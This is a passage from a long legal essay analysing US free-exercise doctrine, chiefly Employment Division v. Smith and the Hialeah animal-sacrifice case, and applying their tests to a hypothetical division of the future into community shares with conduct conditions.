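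O'Connor thought this left believers very little protection. She wrote that few states would be "so naive" as to ban a religious practice directly, and that all the Court's free-exercise cases had concerned general laws. Scalia listed kinds of general law that believers might escape if *Smith* had gone the other way. He included laws against animal cruelty and cited a trial court's ruling in favour of Hialeah, the Florida city that had banned ritual sacrifice. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Hialeah's ordinances because the city had aimed them at one church. The decision gives both justices some support, since it shows that the protection Scalia left can defeat a real law, but one he had cited as an ordinary general law.

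### Text and precedent

Scalia said only that his interpretation was a "permissible reading" of the First Amendment's words. He argued that a general tax does not abridge the freedom of the press just because newspapers have to pay it, and so it need not prohibit the free exercise of religion just because some citizens think funding a government is sinful. O'Connor replied that a law against conduct that is someone's act of worship "manifestly does prohibit" that person's exercise of religion, whether or not it also binds everyone else.

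Her reading of "prohibiting" is the more natural one. A newspaper that pays a tax can still print, while a church that obeyed Oregon's law could not hold its ceremony. A closer comparison would be a general ban on ink. It is hard to believe that judges would dismiss a newspaper's objection to such a ban because it applied to everybody.

The two sides were more evenly matched on precedent. Scalia wrote that the Court had never let religious belief excuse a person from a valid law against conduct the state was free to regulate. He started from *Reynolds* and cited later cases lost by a mother who broke child-labour laws by having her children hand out religious literature, merchants whose Sabbath was not Sunday, men who objected on religious grounds to fighting in a particular war, and an Amish employer who would not pay Social Security taxes. He also quoted *Minersville School District v.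 Gobitis*, a 1940 decision that let schools compel Jehovah's Witness children to salute the flag, which the Court overruled three years later. *Who Protects Religious Liberty?* (2026), an article in the journal *Laws*, describes *Smith* as a return to the logic of *Gobitis*.

O'Connor answered that in the modern cases on Scalia's list, the Court had ruled against the believer only after weighing the government's reasons. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which excused Amish parents from sending their children to school beyond the eighth grade, the Court had said that a rule "neutral on its face" could still burden religion too much. She thought it odd to judge a doctrine by the "win-loss record" of the people who had relied on it.

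Justice O'Connor described the Court's earlier reasoning correctly, though Scalia was largely right about the outcomes. The compelling-interest test came from *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), an unemployment-benefit case, and by Scalia's count the Court had never used it to strike down anything except a denial of such benefits. But the test had at least let believers make the government give its reasons, and they lost that ability under *Smith*.

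### A private right to ignore the law

Scalia borrowed Waite's warning about every citizen becoming a law unto himself and made it more exact. He wrote that the compelling-interest test produces equal treatment in race cases and open debate in speech cases, but would produce "a private right to ignore generally applicable laws" if courts applied it to general laws that burden religion. He argued that many laws would fail the test if judges applied it honestly, and that somebody could escape more laws in a society with more creeds. His examples included laws on conscription, taxes, vaccination, child neglect, traffic, the minimum wage and racial equality.

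O'Connor thought the same list showed courts striking "sensible balances". Scalia replied in a footnote that the balances looked sensible only because the believers had lost every case he cited. He found it horrible that federal judges might do the weighing at all.

Blackmun had better evidence than Scalia. By 1990 the federal government and 23 states exempted religious peyote use, many of them for years, and they did not seem to be overwhelmed by other claims. In the reported cases, everyone who sought a religious exemption for marijuana, LSD or heroin had lost. This does not fully answer Scalia's fear, because he could reply that such claims stayed under control only while judges applied the test weakly. But decades of experience with a test that was strict on paper had produced nothing like the anarchy he predicted.

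His argument also depends on people sharing institutions. A tax system fails if enough people opt out of it, and one unvaccinated family can infect the neighbours. If communities lived far apart on separate shares of the future, an exemption from contributing to the common defence would still raise this problem, but an exemption from a drug ban might hardly affect anyone outside the share. The worry then would be for people inside it who had not chosen the practice.

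### Which practices are central

A court could limit the number of exemptions by protecting only a religion's central practices, as California's supreme court had done for peyote in *Woody*. Scalia rejected this approach, arguing that no principle of law lets a judge contradict a believer who says an act is central to his faith. But he also thought the old test was unworkable without ranking practices by how central they are, because the government would then need as strong a reason to stop guests throwing rice at church weddings as to stop the weddings.

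O'Connor agreed that judges should not decide which practices are central to a religion. She wanted them to ask whether the belief is sincere and whether the law burdens it, though she conceded that the distinction between these questions and centrality was a fine one. Blackmun preferred to ask how severely a ban affects believers, who in this case could not perform their essential ritual without peyote. Scalia replied that asking how much the loss of a practice would hurt believers is the same as asking how much the practice matters to them.

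He was right about that, but his rule leaves the question to legislators, who must decide how much each rite matters when they exempt one and not another. They may never have met a member of the smaller creed, while a judge has at least heard witnesses.

The designers of a divided future might be able to let each creed rank its own practices. Each community could name in advance a small, fixed number of practices to protect, and accept the general rules for everything else. Because places would be limited, a creed would have reason to list marriage rather than rice-throwing. As far as the cases show, no court has tried anything like this. Some believers would think it impious to rank God's commandments, and a creed could list torture, so the scheme would still need outer limits set by someone else.

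### Leaving exemptions to legislatures

Scalia expected a society that values religious freedom to write exemptions into its laws, as Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico had for peyote. He accepted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put uncommon practices at "a relative disadvantage", but he called this an "unavoidable consequence of democratic government" and preferred it to having judges weigh every law against every belief.

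O'Connor replied that the First Amendment exists to protect people whose practices the majority does not share and may dislike. She quoted Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in the 1943 decision ending compulsory flag salutes that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". *Who Protects Religious Liberty?* finds an earlier version of Scalia's position in the *Federalist*, where Alexander Hamilton argued that freedom of the press would depend on public opinion whatever a constitution declared.

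The Mormons' experience supports Hamilton, since the judges of their day were as hostile to polygamy as Congress was. But a small group that could never win over a legislature with votes can sometimes persuade a court with evidence, as the defendants in *Woody* did in 1964. If believers can obtain an exemption only by winning a vote, those who would lose it have no protection.

### The same test, opposite results

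O'Connor applied the compelling-interest test to Oregon's law and upheld it, though she called the question close. She reasoned that peyote affects the body the same way whatever the user's motive, and that Oregon could not prevent all possession of the drug, or trafficking in it, if it let some people possess it.

Blackmun applied the same test and would have struck the ban down as it applied to the church. He argued that the court should weigh the state's interest in refusing this particular exception, because almost any law serves health or safety, and one group's ritual will look trivial beside an interest as large as the war on drugs. Oregon had no evidence that religious peyote use had ever harmed anyone, and had not raised the health argument in its own courts. The church treated use outside the ritual as sacrilege and taught its members to avoid alcohol. Federal authorities had also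 found little peyote trafficking, seizing 19.4 pounds between 1980 and 1987, compared with more than 15 million pounds of marijuana.

Blackmun had the stronger argument, because O'Connor's reasons would defeat almost any claim for a religious exemption from a drug law. Their disagreement also shows that applying strict scrutiny to conditions on shares of the future would settle little until the test's designers decide whether rule-makers must justify the rule as a whole or their refusal to make an exception.

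### Two exceptions to the rule

Scalia had to explain why believers had won some earlier cases, and he did it with two exceptions.

One exception to the rule concerns individualized exemptions, which an official may grant after judging a person's particular reasons. In *Sherbert* and similar cases, states denied unemployment benefits to people who had refused work "without good cause", so officials had to decide whose reasons were good enough. Scalia wrote that a state with such a system may not refuse exemptions for religious hardship without a compelling reason. A general criminal ban involves no such inquiry. The distinction makes sense, because an official who accepts family trouble as an excuse but rejects Sabbath observance has made a judgment about religion.

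But the exception fits the facts of *Smith* awkwardly. Smith and Black had also applied for unemployment benefit, and the exception did not help them because the refusal rested on a criminal law. O'Connor objected that a criminal ban is, if anything, a heavier burden than a condition on a benefit, yet under Scalia's scheme courts can review the ban less strictly.

Later courts have relied heavily on this exception, and it now matters more than the chance that the justices will overrule *Smith*. In April 2026 they agreed to hear the Colorado preschool case, *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, including the question of what proves that a law is not generally applicable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Court Has No Interest In Overruling Smith* (2026) reported that they declined to consider overruling *Smith*. After the argument on 3 November, CBS News' *Supreme Court seems likely to side with Catholic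 preschools in fight* described the justices as leaning towards the schools. The most likely outcome is therefore that *Smith* survives with a wider exception.

Scalia's other exception covers what he called a "hybrid situation", in which someone combines a religious claim with a claim under another constitutional right. He used it to explain *Yoder*, where the Amish had also relied on the right of parents to direct their children's education, and *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940), where the Court struck down a licensing system for religious solicitation that also restricted speech. He said the peyote claim had no connection with speech or parental rights.

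Justice O'Connor thought Justice Scalia had invented the category of hybrid cases to get around two awkward precedents, both of which expressly relied on the Free Exercise Clause. That is a little unfair in the case of *Yoder*, which does speak of the interests of parenthood "combined" with a free-exercise claim. But the category's logic is weak, as Justice David Souter explained in 1993 in his separate opinion in the Hialeah case. If it is enough for a second right to be involved, the exception leaves little of the rule and covers *Smith* itself, because a peyote ceremony is also an expressive gathering of people. If the second right must be strong enough to win by itself, the religious claim adds nothing.

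Applied to conduct conditions, the hybrid exception would favour creeds whose distinctive practices are preaching or raising children over creeds whose distinctive practices are eating a plant or killing an animal. Neither the importance of those practices to believers nor the harm they do would justify the difference.

### Wine and peyote

Legislatures have sometimes made the kind of religious exemption Scalia trusted them to make. National Prohibition would have made Catholic communion and the Jewish Sabbath blessing over wine illegal in their usual form, but the *Volstead Act* (1920), which enforced it, exempted wine "for sacramental purposes, or like religious rites". Dealers needed a permit and could supply only clergy or other authorized officers of a congregation. Some states added further controls. In 1925, the Washington State Legislature required clergy to get a permit from the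 county prosecutor.

People abused the wine exemption on a large scale. According to ProQuest (2018), a company that sells research databases, no recognized standard determined who counted as a rabbi, so men who were not even Jewish declared themselves rabbis to obtain wine. In June 1922 the American Jewish Committee complained of outright bootlegging. Congress kept the exemption until Prohibition ended.

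It gave no such protection to the ceremonies of Native Americans. Blackmun's dissent quotes a history of federal policy in the same years. In 1921 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, Charles Burke, reminded his staff to punish Indians for dances that involved prolonged celebration or the "reckless giving away of property". Two years later he banned everyone under 50 from dancing at all.

The risk of abuse cannot explain why Oregon had no exemption for peyote decades after Prohibition allowed sacramental wine. Peyote is bitter and often makes people sick, it grows in quantity in only one American state, and hardly anyone sold it illegally. The laws' aims are a better explanation, since the lawmakers behind Prohibition were targeting saloons and drunkenness, and their constitutional amendment banned liquor only "for beverage purposes". But a ban on recreational drugs is not obviously aimed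 at ceremonies either. The plainest difference is that Catholics, Jews and many Protestants used wine in worship and voted in large numbers, while the Native American Church was small and most Oregonians had probably never met a member.

Some of the record supports Scalia. Legislatures or courts in nearly half the states had protected religious peyote use before *Smith*, and so had federal drug regulators. In 1991 Oregon's legislature made good-faith religious use a defence to a peyote charge. In 1994 Congress amended the American Indian Religious Freedom Act so that no state could forbid Indians to use peyote in traditional ceremonies. Within five years of the church's loss in court, legislators had given it roughly the protection it had sought there.

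That success depended on unusual circumstances. *Smith* alarmed large denominations because the rule applied to them too. Their campaign produced the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, and the peyote law followed the next year. Congress also has a special legal relationship with Indian tribes, and it limited the 1994 law to their members. Smith was a Klamath, but Black belonged to no tribe and would have had to rely on Oregon's defence.

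Religious groups with fewer political allies got much less protection. The Ethiopian Zion Coptic Church, which used marijuana as a sacrament, lost repeatedly in court, and Congress passed no law to protect it. Blackmun would not have exempted it either. He noted that its members were supposed to smoke "continually all day" and that the illegal trade in marijuana was enormous. The church's case for an exemption was weaker than the Native American Church's on the merits as well as politically, so its failure does not show that legislators were merely prejudiced.

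The timing of the exemptions may matter more for a division of the future than their number. Congress protected communion wine in the same statute that enforced Prohibition, so priests didn't have to break the law before getting an exemption. Oregon protected religious peyote users only in 1991, after two men had lost their jobs and then their case in the Supreme Court. If the terms attached to shares were hard to amend, a small creed that the drafters overlooked might never get an exemption.

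## How courts detect a hidden target

The people who write a rule sometimes overlook a small creed and sometimes want it gone. *Smith* still protects believers from a law written to suppress them, but only if judges can recognize such a law, and officials who dislike a religion can usually word a ban neutrally. The fullest American example of judges recognizing one is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Church of Lukumi Babalu Aye v. City of Hialeah* (1993), in which all nine justices voted to strike down a Florida city's laws against animal sacrifice.

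### From April to September 1987

Santeria began in nineteenth-century Cuba, where enslaved Yoruba people from West Africa combined their own religion with Roman Catholicism. Its followers honour spirits called orishas, who are powerful but not immortal and depend on sacrifices to survive. Worshippers sacrifice chickens, goats, turtles and other animals at births, marriages, deaths and initiations, and to cure the sick. They kill the animal by cutting the arteries in its neck, then cook and eat it, except after healing and death rites. Because of persecution in Cuba, few of the 50,000 or more followers in South Florida practised openly.

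In April 1987 the church of Ernesto Pichardo, a Santeria priest, leased land in Hialeah and announced plans for a house of worship, a school, a cultural centre and a museum. At an emergency public session on 9 June, the city council passed a resolution noting residents' concern that "certain religions" might offend public morals, peace or safety. It also passed an ordinance adopting Florida's animal-cruelty law, which punishes anyone who "unnecessarily" kills an animal.

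Florida did not let cities make cruelty rules that conflicted with its own, so the city attorney asked the state's attorney general whether Hialeah could ban religious sacrifice. The attorney general replied in July that killing an animal in a ritual for purposes other than food was not "necessary", and that state law therefore already prohibited it. In August the council resolved to prosecute anyone who practised animal sacrifice, and in September it added three ordinances.

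- The possession ordinance (8 September) forbade keeping or killing an animal for food if the owner killed animals in "any type of ritual". It exempted licensed businesses slaughtering animals raised for food.
- The sacrifice ordinance (22 September) banned sacrifice everywhere in the city. It defined sacrifice as unnecessarily killing or tormenting an animal in a ritual or ceremony "not for the primary purpose of food consumption".
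- The slaughterhouse ordinance (also 22 September) confined slaughter for food to certain zones, but exempted people who slaughtered small numbers of pigs or cattle for sale under a state exemption.

Every vote was unanimous. An offender faced a fine of up to $500, up to 60 days in jail, or both.

The church sued. After a nine-day trial, a federal judge conceded that the ordinances were "not religiously neutral" but held that the city had compelling reasons for them, including public health and the prevention of cruelty. *Generally Applicable Law and the Free Exercise of Religion*, a law review article, notes that the appeals court upheld the ordinances in a four-sentence unpublished order. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in an opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy.

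### Reading the words and the exceptions

Kennedy started with the text. A law is not facially neutral if it refers to a religious practice in words that have no secular meaning. The church argued that "sacrifice" and "ritual" were such words. Kennedy treated them as some evidence of targeting but not proof, because both words also have secular uses. The June resolution was more revealing. It referred to "certain religions", and nobody suggested that the council meant any religion but Santeria.

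Kennedy rejected the city's argument that the court should look only at the law's text. He wrote that the Free Exercise Clause protects against hostility "which is masked as well as overt", and that a law's effect in operation is strong evidence of its object.

The sacrifice ordinance shows how a law can target a religion without naming it. A killing broke the ordinance only if it was unnecessary, which in the city's view excluded hunting and pest control. It also had to take place in a ritual or ceremony, which excluded ordinary slaughterhouses, and its main purpose could not be food, which excluded kosher slaughter. Santeria worshippers usually eat the animal, but they kill it chiefly as an offering, so they met all three requirements and almost nobody else did. Each requirement might sound reasonable by itself, but Kennedy called the combined result a "religious gerrymander", after the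 practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a chosen winner.

Someone reviewing a condition on shares of the future could use the same method, although this would extend the case to a question no court has considered. The reviewer would go through the condition phrase by phrase and note which communities each phrase exempts. Exceptions alone prove little, because most rules written in good faith have them too. They are suspicious if they exempt people who do the same damage as followers of the creed still covered.

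The cruelty ordinance had the broadest wording, and the city called it the "epitome" of a neutral rule. Kennedy found the problem in how officials interpreted the word "unnecessarily." They considered hunting, slaughter for food, pest extermination and euthanasia necessary, but killing for religious reasons unnecessary. A Florida court had also held that training greyhounds with live rabbits was not unnecessary. Since officials had to evaluate people's reasons for killing, Kennedy compared the ordinance to the systems of individualized exemptions that *Smith* had excepted from its rule.

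The attorney general had apparently defined an unnecessary killing as one that is in no sense "beneficial or useful to the person killing the animal". A worshipper who believes that a sacrifice will heal a sick relative considers it useful. Officials could call it useless only by assuming that Santeria was false, which is a judgment American governments are not supposed to make. A conduct condition against "needless" suffering or "wasteful" use of resources would invite the same mistake, because disagreements about what is needless are largely disagreements about what is valuable.

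### A ban wider than its reasons

The city said it wanted to prevent cruelty and protect public health. Kennedy reasoned that when a law restricts far more religious conduct than its stated aims require, and nothing else explains the excess, a court may infer that suppressing the religion was the real aim.

The city could have addressed its concerns with narrower rules. If people left carcasses in public places, it could regulate the disposal of organic waste. If they kept animals in bad conditions, it could set standards for everyone who kept animals. If the Santeria method of cutting the arteries was less reliable than the kosher one, as the trial judge had found, it could regulate methods of slaughter. The city's lawyer also conceded that a Santeria sacrifice would be illegal even in a licensed and inspected slaughterhouse, where most of the health concerns would disappear.

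The trial judge thought narrower rules would be unenforceable because Santeria was secretive and had no central authority to make its members comply. Kennedy replied that if the city could not stop people from dumping carcasses in public, it could hardly stop them from killing animals in private. His reply is convincing about carcasses but less so about cruelty, because inspectors would find it much harder to check how skilfully a priest used a knife in a private house than to establish that a sacrifice had taken place. Hasty drafting can also make a law too broad, so excess breadth is better treated as supporting evidence of a hidden target than as proof.

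The slaughterhouse ordinance did not have this defect, since it covered a good deal of secular slaughter and was not obviously too broad. Kennedy struck it down anyway because the council had passed it on the same day as the sacrifice ordinance and in response to the same church. He left open whether it could have survived alone. Rule-makers can therefore lose a defensible rule by passing it together with one they cannot defend.

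### The killings Hialeah allowed

Kennedy's second main finding was that the ordinances were underinclusive, meaning that they left unregulated other conduct causing the harm they were supposed to prevent. The city and state between them allowed people to:

- fish, and hunt with the help of live animals;
- exterminate rats and mice at home, and put out poison in their yards;
- put down stray or unwanted animals;
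- inflict pain on animals for medical research.

The gaps were just as large for public health. Hunters could take carcasses home and dispose of them without regulation. Witnesses testified that restaurants' badly handled garbage created the same hazards, but the ordinances did not cover restaurants. The city worried about worshippers eating uninspected meat, but hunters and anglers could eat whatever they caught, and farmers could serve uninspected meat from their own animals to nonpaying guests.

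Hialeah's lawyers answered that the importance of killing for food was "self-evident", that pest control was "obviously justified", and that putting down surplus animals "makes sense". Kennedy objected that these assertions did not explain why religion alone should bear the burden. The city could have defended some of the exemptions better. Rats spread disease and medical research can save lives, so a government might reasonably accept animal suffering for those purposes and refuse it for others. But people often hunt and fish for recreation, and a city that allows this has little basis for claiming that religious sacrifice is too trivial a reason to kill an animal.

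The U.S. Supreme Court did not specify how many gaps make a law fail. It did not need to, because it found the gaps in these ordinances "substantial, not inconsequential" and the ordinances well below any minimum standard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Increasingly Dangerous Variants of the "Most-Favored-Nation" Theory of Religious Liberty* traces a later and much stricter test of comparable conduct to this ruling.

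Underinclusion also helped defeat the city under strict scrutiny. A government that leaves most of a harm unregulated will struggle to convince a judge that preventing it is an interest of the highest order. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought the Court did not need to weigh the city's reasons, because a law that singles out religion cannot be narrowly tailored to any compelling interest and so automatically fails strict scrutiny.

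### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Kennedy borrowed a test from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a sex-discrimination case, to decide whether the council had meant to suppress Santeria. Massachusetts preferred military veterans for state jobs, and more than 98 percent of its veterans were men. The legislators must have known that women would lose jobs as a result, but the Supreme Court upheld the preference because it found no sign that they had adopted it to hurt women. Under this test, lawmakers discriminate on purpose if they choose a law at least partly "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

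One way to apply the test is to ask whether the government would still want the law if it no longer affected the religion. Oregon would still have wanted its drug law if the Native American Church had replaced peyote with tea, but Hialeah would have had almost nothing left to prohibit if Santeria priests had given up sacrifice.

Showing that a council banned sacrifice "because of" the ban's effect on sacrifice does not quite settle whether it was targeting the religion, since it might have despised the religion or pitied the animals. A legislature that outlaws human sacrifice also wants to stop it, and nobody would call that persecution. The trial judge had found that Hialeah's purpose was to end animal sacrifice, whatever the reason it was practiced, and not to keep the church out.

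Courts can best tell such councils apart by looking at how they treat the same harm when it has a secular cause. A council moved by pity would have acted against other painful killings too. The many killings Hialeah permitted are therefore better evidence of its object than its wish to stop the sacrifices.

Kennedy also relied on timing. The city claimed that animal sacrifice had caused significant problems before the church announced its plans, but the council did nothing about them until June 1987, a few weeks after the announcement. The timing is only modest evidence of targeting, because legislatures often ignore a practice until it becomes visible, and a council worried only about public health might also have acted on hearing that regular public sacrifices were coming.

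The statements recorded at the June meeting were harder to explain away. Councilman Martinez said that people in Cuba had gone to jail for practising Santeria, and the audience applauded. Councilman Cardoso said that the church's followers violated "everything this country stands for". The council's president asked, "What can we do to prevent the Church from opening?" The police department's chaplain called Santeria an abomination and urged the council not to let the church exist. People in the crowd taunted Pichardo when he spoke.

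Some of these remarks are more useful than others. The chaplain and the crowd had no vote, and Cardoso's remark shows contempt but doesn't connect it to any provision. Councilman Mejides said that kosher slaughter had a "real purpose", and that the Bible permitted the sacrifice of animals for food but not, he believed, for anything else. The sacrifice ordinance later drew the same line. His statement is more useful than evidence of general hostility because it shows how a theological opinion could have become a legal definition.

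### Whether lawmakers' motives should count

Only Justice John Paul Stevens joined the part of Kennedy's opinion that discussed timing and statements. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, wrote separately to reject it. The Court therefore struck down the ordinances unanimously without agreeing that the councillors' statements were relevant.

Scalia thought it virtually impossible to find the single motive of a group, since its members may vote the same way for different reasons. He also argued that the First Amendment refers to the effects of laws, not the purposes of the people who pass them. On this view, a council that set out to suppress Santeria but passed laws so inept that the sacrifices continued would not have prohibited anyone's religion. The Hialeah ordinances would be invalid because they singled out a religious practice, even if every councillor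 had wanted only to prevent cruelty, which Scalia thought might have been true.

Scalia's examples prove that a bad motive is neither sufficient nor necessary to condemn a law, but motive may still be relevant. When a law with fairly even wording stops a religious practice, it may be a disguised attack, or an honest policy that stops the practice only as a side effect. The councillors' reasons are then the obvious evidence of which it is.

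Scalia's argument from the constitutional text is also hard to reconcile with his own opinion in *Smith*. Oregon's drug law had the effect of prohibiting a religious ceremony, and he upheld it because that effect was incidental. Justice David Souter, who agreed that Hialeah should lose but thought the Court should reconsider *Smith*, pointed out that the clause's words do not distinguish between laws aimed at religious exercise and laws that merely have the effect of prohibiting it. Scalia could reply that a law's design reveals its object without examining the legislators' thoughts. That position is workable, but it requires inferring purpose from the law's structure, so it doesn't rest on effects alone.

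A practical objection supports him better. If a court strikes down a rule because of what its drafters said, a more discreet body can pass the same rule again, so the believers would gain little and officials would learn to keep quiet. The people who draft the terms of a divided future would probably have excellent legal advice, and their records might contain no hostile remarks. So although open contempt should count against a conduct condition, the lack of it should not count in the condition's favour.

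### A wedding cake and a travel ban

The Supreme Court returned to the issue in two cases decided 22 days apart in June 2018. In the first, *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission*, the baker Jack Phillips had refused on religious grounds to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, and Colorado's civil rights commission found that he had broken the state's anti-discrimination law. At a public hearing, one commissioner said that people had used religious freedom to justify slavery and the Holocaust, and called such arguments "one of the most despicable pieces of rhetoric".

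Phillips won by seven votes to two. Kennedy, again writing for the Court, used the list of relevant evidence from *Lukumi*: the historical background, the events leading to the decision, and what the officials had said. Only Stevens had joined the passage containing that list in 1993, but now it was part of a majority opinion. Kennedy acknowledged that the justices had disagreed about using lawmakers' statements as evidence, but said this case was different because the commissioners had been acting like judges in a particular person's case. He also noted that Colorado had let other bakers refuse to make cakes with messages against same-sex marriage. The National Constitution Center notes that the Court did not resolve the wider conflict between First Amendment rights and civil rights laws.

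Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that the commission was only one of several bodies that had considered the case, including an appeals court whose neutrality nobody questioned. Her point is good if the later review was really independent, but a person is entitled to a fair hearing at each stage. The distinction between judging a person and making a general law is also sound, because a commissioner's contempt for someone's beliefs can directly affect the result of that person's case, while a legislator is one voice among many. This suggests that, in dividing the future, officials who decide whether a particular community has broken a condition should be held to stricter standards than the assembly that writes it.

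The second case, *Trump v. Hawaii*, involved much stronger evidence of hostility. In December 2015, as a presidential candidate, Donald Trump called for a "total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". In his first year in office he issued three restrictions on travel from certain countries. The third, which followed a review by several government agencies, did not mention religion. By the time of the ruling it covered seven countries, five of them with Muslim majorities.

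The Court upheld the third restriction by five votes to four. Kennedy, who had written both *Lukumi* and *Masterpiece*, voted with the majority. Chief Justice John Roberts assumed that judges could look at Trump's statements but applied rational basis review, asking only whether the policy had a plausible connection to national security. He pointed to the agencies' review, the exceptions for some travellers, and the many Muslims elsewhere whom the policy did not affect. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, saying that the Court had just ruled for Phillips because of a few officials' remarks and was now overlooking far worse ones from the president.

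The two cases differ legally, because the challengers in *Trump* relied on the clause against establishing a religion and American courts have long deferred to presidents on immigration. Even so, Sotomayor was right about the evidence. The statements did not change the outcome because the Court had chosen a lenient standard that accepted a lawful explanation even if it was not the real one. The stated reason for many conditions on shares of the future would be security, such as preventing one community from threatening another. If reviewers trusted every such claim as much as Roberts trusted the government's claim in *Trump*, they would seldom find a disguised exclusion.

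### The Morrill Act on the same list

Kennedy acknowledged in *Lukumi* that a law may hurt one religion badly without targeting it, because "a social harm may have been a legitimate concern of government". His examples were *Reynolds* and, more surprisingly, *Davis v. Beason*, which had allowed Idaho to take the vote from Mormons who had committed no crime. Three years later, in *Romer*, he rejected much of *Davis*. *Polygamists Out of the Closet* (Sealing, 2010) recounts how Scalia used the *Lukumi* citation against him in *Romer*.

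Kennedy did not apply the tests he used on Hialeah's ordinances to the law in *Reynolds*. Sealing argues that bans on polygamy would fail those tests because antipathy to a religion produced the bans. FindLaw's *The Marriage Debate and Polygamy* disagrees, arguing that the laws were facially neutral and that motive is not generally relevant. The answer depends heavily on which part of the 1862 act one examines. The comparison below is an inference from the act's text and history, and a court might weigh the items differently.

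Reynolds broke the first section of Congress's Morrill Act, formally titled *An Act to punish and prevent the Practice of Polygamy*. Its wording is neutral because it covers "every person" in a federal territory who marries while a husband or wife is alive. Its exceptions, for people whose spouse has been missing for five years or whose earlier marriage ended in divorce or annulment, don't separate Mormons from other bigamists either. A man who hid his first marriage from his second wife committed the same crime as Reynolds. The section doesn't require an official to judge whether a marriage was necessary.

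The other sections do badly on neutrality. The second names the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter Day Saints and annuls the law that incorporated it, along with other Utah laws, so far as they supported polygamy. It describes plural marriage as "evasively called spiritual marriage" and refers to its disguise by "sacraments" and "ceremonies". Hialeah's drafters were more careful. Congress added that the act should not affect anyone's right to worship according to conscience, but that promise cannot make the section neutral when Congress used the same section to mock a religion's name for its own rite.

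The third section caps the land that religious and charitable bodies may hold. It names no church, but it is far broader than a law against polygamy needs to be, since it would have applied equally to a church whose members all had one spouse. A sceptic would call this breadth the act's clearest sign of a hidden target.

Timing and statements count against the whole act, though not decisively. Congress passed it ten years after the church publicly announced its doctrine of plural marriage. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that the Republican platform of 1856 had called polygamy and slavery "twin relics of barbarism". On its face, that phrase condemns a practice rather than a faith. According to Light Planet, a website about Mormonism, the states had banned bigamy well before the conflict in Utah, so Congress did not invent the offence to catch Mormons. Hialeah's definition of sacrifice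 had no comparable tradition behind it.

Underinclusion is the hardest item to score. The 1862 act did not punish adultery, so a married man could live openly with a mistress without violating it, as long as he did not marry her. Congress did not make adultery a federal crime in the territories until 1887. The act left out much of the harm if its aim was to protect wives from unfaithful or neglectful husbands, but very little if its aim was to protect marriage as a legal status, because an adulterer does not claim to have two wives. The result depends on how generally one describes the aim, and the government's lawyers will choose the description that best fits what the act covers.

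On the law's design alone, the bigamy section would probably pass and the other two would fail. But Kennedy struck down Hialeah's slaughterhouse ordinance because of the ordinances that accompanied it, and the bigamy section was in the same statute as an attack on a named church. All three sections could therefore fail under Kennedy's approach, though the bigamy section could survive under Scalia's. The long history of ordinary bigamy laws makes Scalia's result more persuasive, at least on the narrow question of whether the section singled out a religion.

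The Utah Supreme Court reached a similar result about a modern law in *State of Utah v. Green* (2004). Thomas Green lived with several women he called his wives, but he divorced each legal wife before marrying the next, so he never had two marriage licences at once. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of bigamy, then persuaded a judge to declare him legally married to one of the women, so that living with four others counted as the crime. The court applied *Lukumi* and upheld his convictions. It found that "cohabit" was a secular word, that the statute had no exemptions narrowing it to polygamists, and that the state had used the statute before against a man whose bigamy was not religious. It refused to consider the legislators' motives because only one other justice had joined the part of Kennedy's *Lukumi* opinion that did so.

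Chief Justice Christine Durham agreed with the result reluctantly. She observed that Green had behaved much like the many citizens who move in with a new partner while still married to someone else. If the state prosecutes only the religious households, a neutral statute can operate as a targeted one. Scalia had said that a law may target a religion through its "enforcement". Dorf on Law's *Polygamy, Substantive Due Process and Free Exercise* (2014) reports that a federal district judge took this view of Utah's cohabitation ban in 2013, holding that in practice the state used it against religious polygamists. An appeals court later set the decision aside as moot.

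The polygamy laws also show a weakness in looking for underinclusion. When outsiders have no wish to engage in a creed's practice, hostile drafters can ban it for everyone without restricting anything they want to do themselves, and a search for suspicious exceptions will find none. A monogamous majority loses nothing from a general ban on plural marriage, and only the paperclip sect would mind a rule against turning much of a share into wire goods. Hialeah, by contrast, could have made its ban even-handed only by restricting hunting, fishing and pest control, and its own voters would have objected.

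### A cruelty law applied to everyone

Blackmun warned that the unanimous decision against Hialeah did not settle how strong a government's interest in preventing cruelty to animals might be. He wrote that a harder case would arise if Santeria worshippers asked for an exemption from a law that applied to everyone and was sincerely meant to protect animals, but he declined to decide it. He noted that many animal-welfare organizations had filed briefs, and said their concern was not "to be treated lightly".

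Under *Smith*, the worshippers would have to stop. Blackmun still thought *Smith* was wrong and would have made the government justify refusing them an exemption.

Souter described this disagreement in terms of formal and substantive neutrality. A law is formally neutral if it does not aim at religion. It is substantively neutral only if the government also makes allowance for the law's different effects on different religions, usually by granting exemptions. Prohibition without an exception for communion wine would have been formally neutral, but Souter doubted that it would have been substantively neutral. He added that the end of persecution would mean little to members of a formerly persecuted sect if general laws still stopped them from practising their religion.

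An even-handed cruelty law would be much harder to condemn than Hialeah's ordinances. Suppose every share of the future came with a ban on killing any animal that can suffer, whether for food, sport, research or worship. Hunters and meat-eaters would lose something too, and the drafters might have no feelings about Santeria. Its worshippers would still lose the offerings they believe their gods need to survive. The rule would pass every test that Hialeah's ordinances failed, and whether it was fair to the worshippers would depend on how much weight to give the animals.

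## Exceptions granted to others

Most laws, unlike that ban on killing animals, have exceptions. Suppose the ban's drafters, who have nothing against Santeria, add one for medical research. A priest who may not sacrifice a goat can now object that laboratories may kill animals. In the Hialeah case, exceptions like this helped to show that the council meant to suppress Santeria sacrifice. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has held that an exception can bring a law under strict scrutiny even if nobody who passed it disliked the religion.

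The *Smith* rule covers only laws that are "generally applicable." A law can fail that requirement by letting an official excuse people at will, or by containing a fixed exception for secular conduct that threatens the law's aim as much as the religious conduct does. A drafter who removes the official's discretion may still leave a fixed exception in place, so a reviewer has to look for both.

### A power nobody had used

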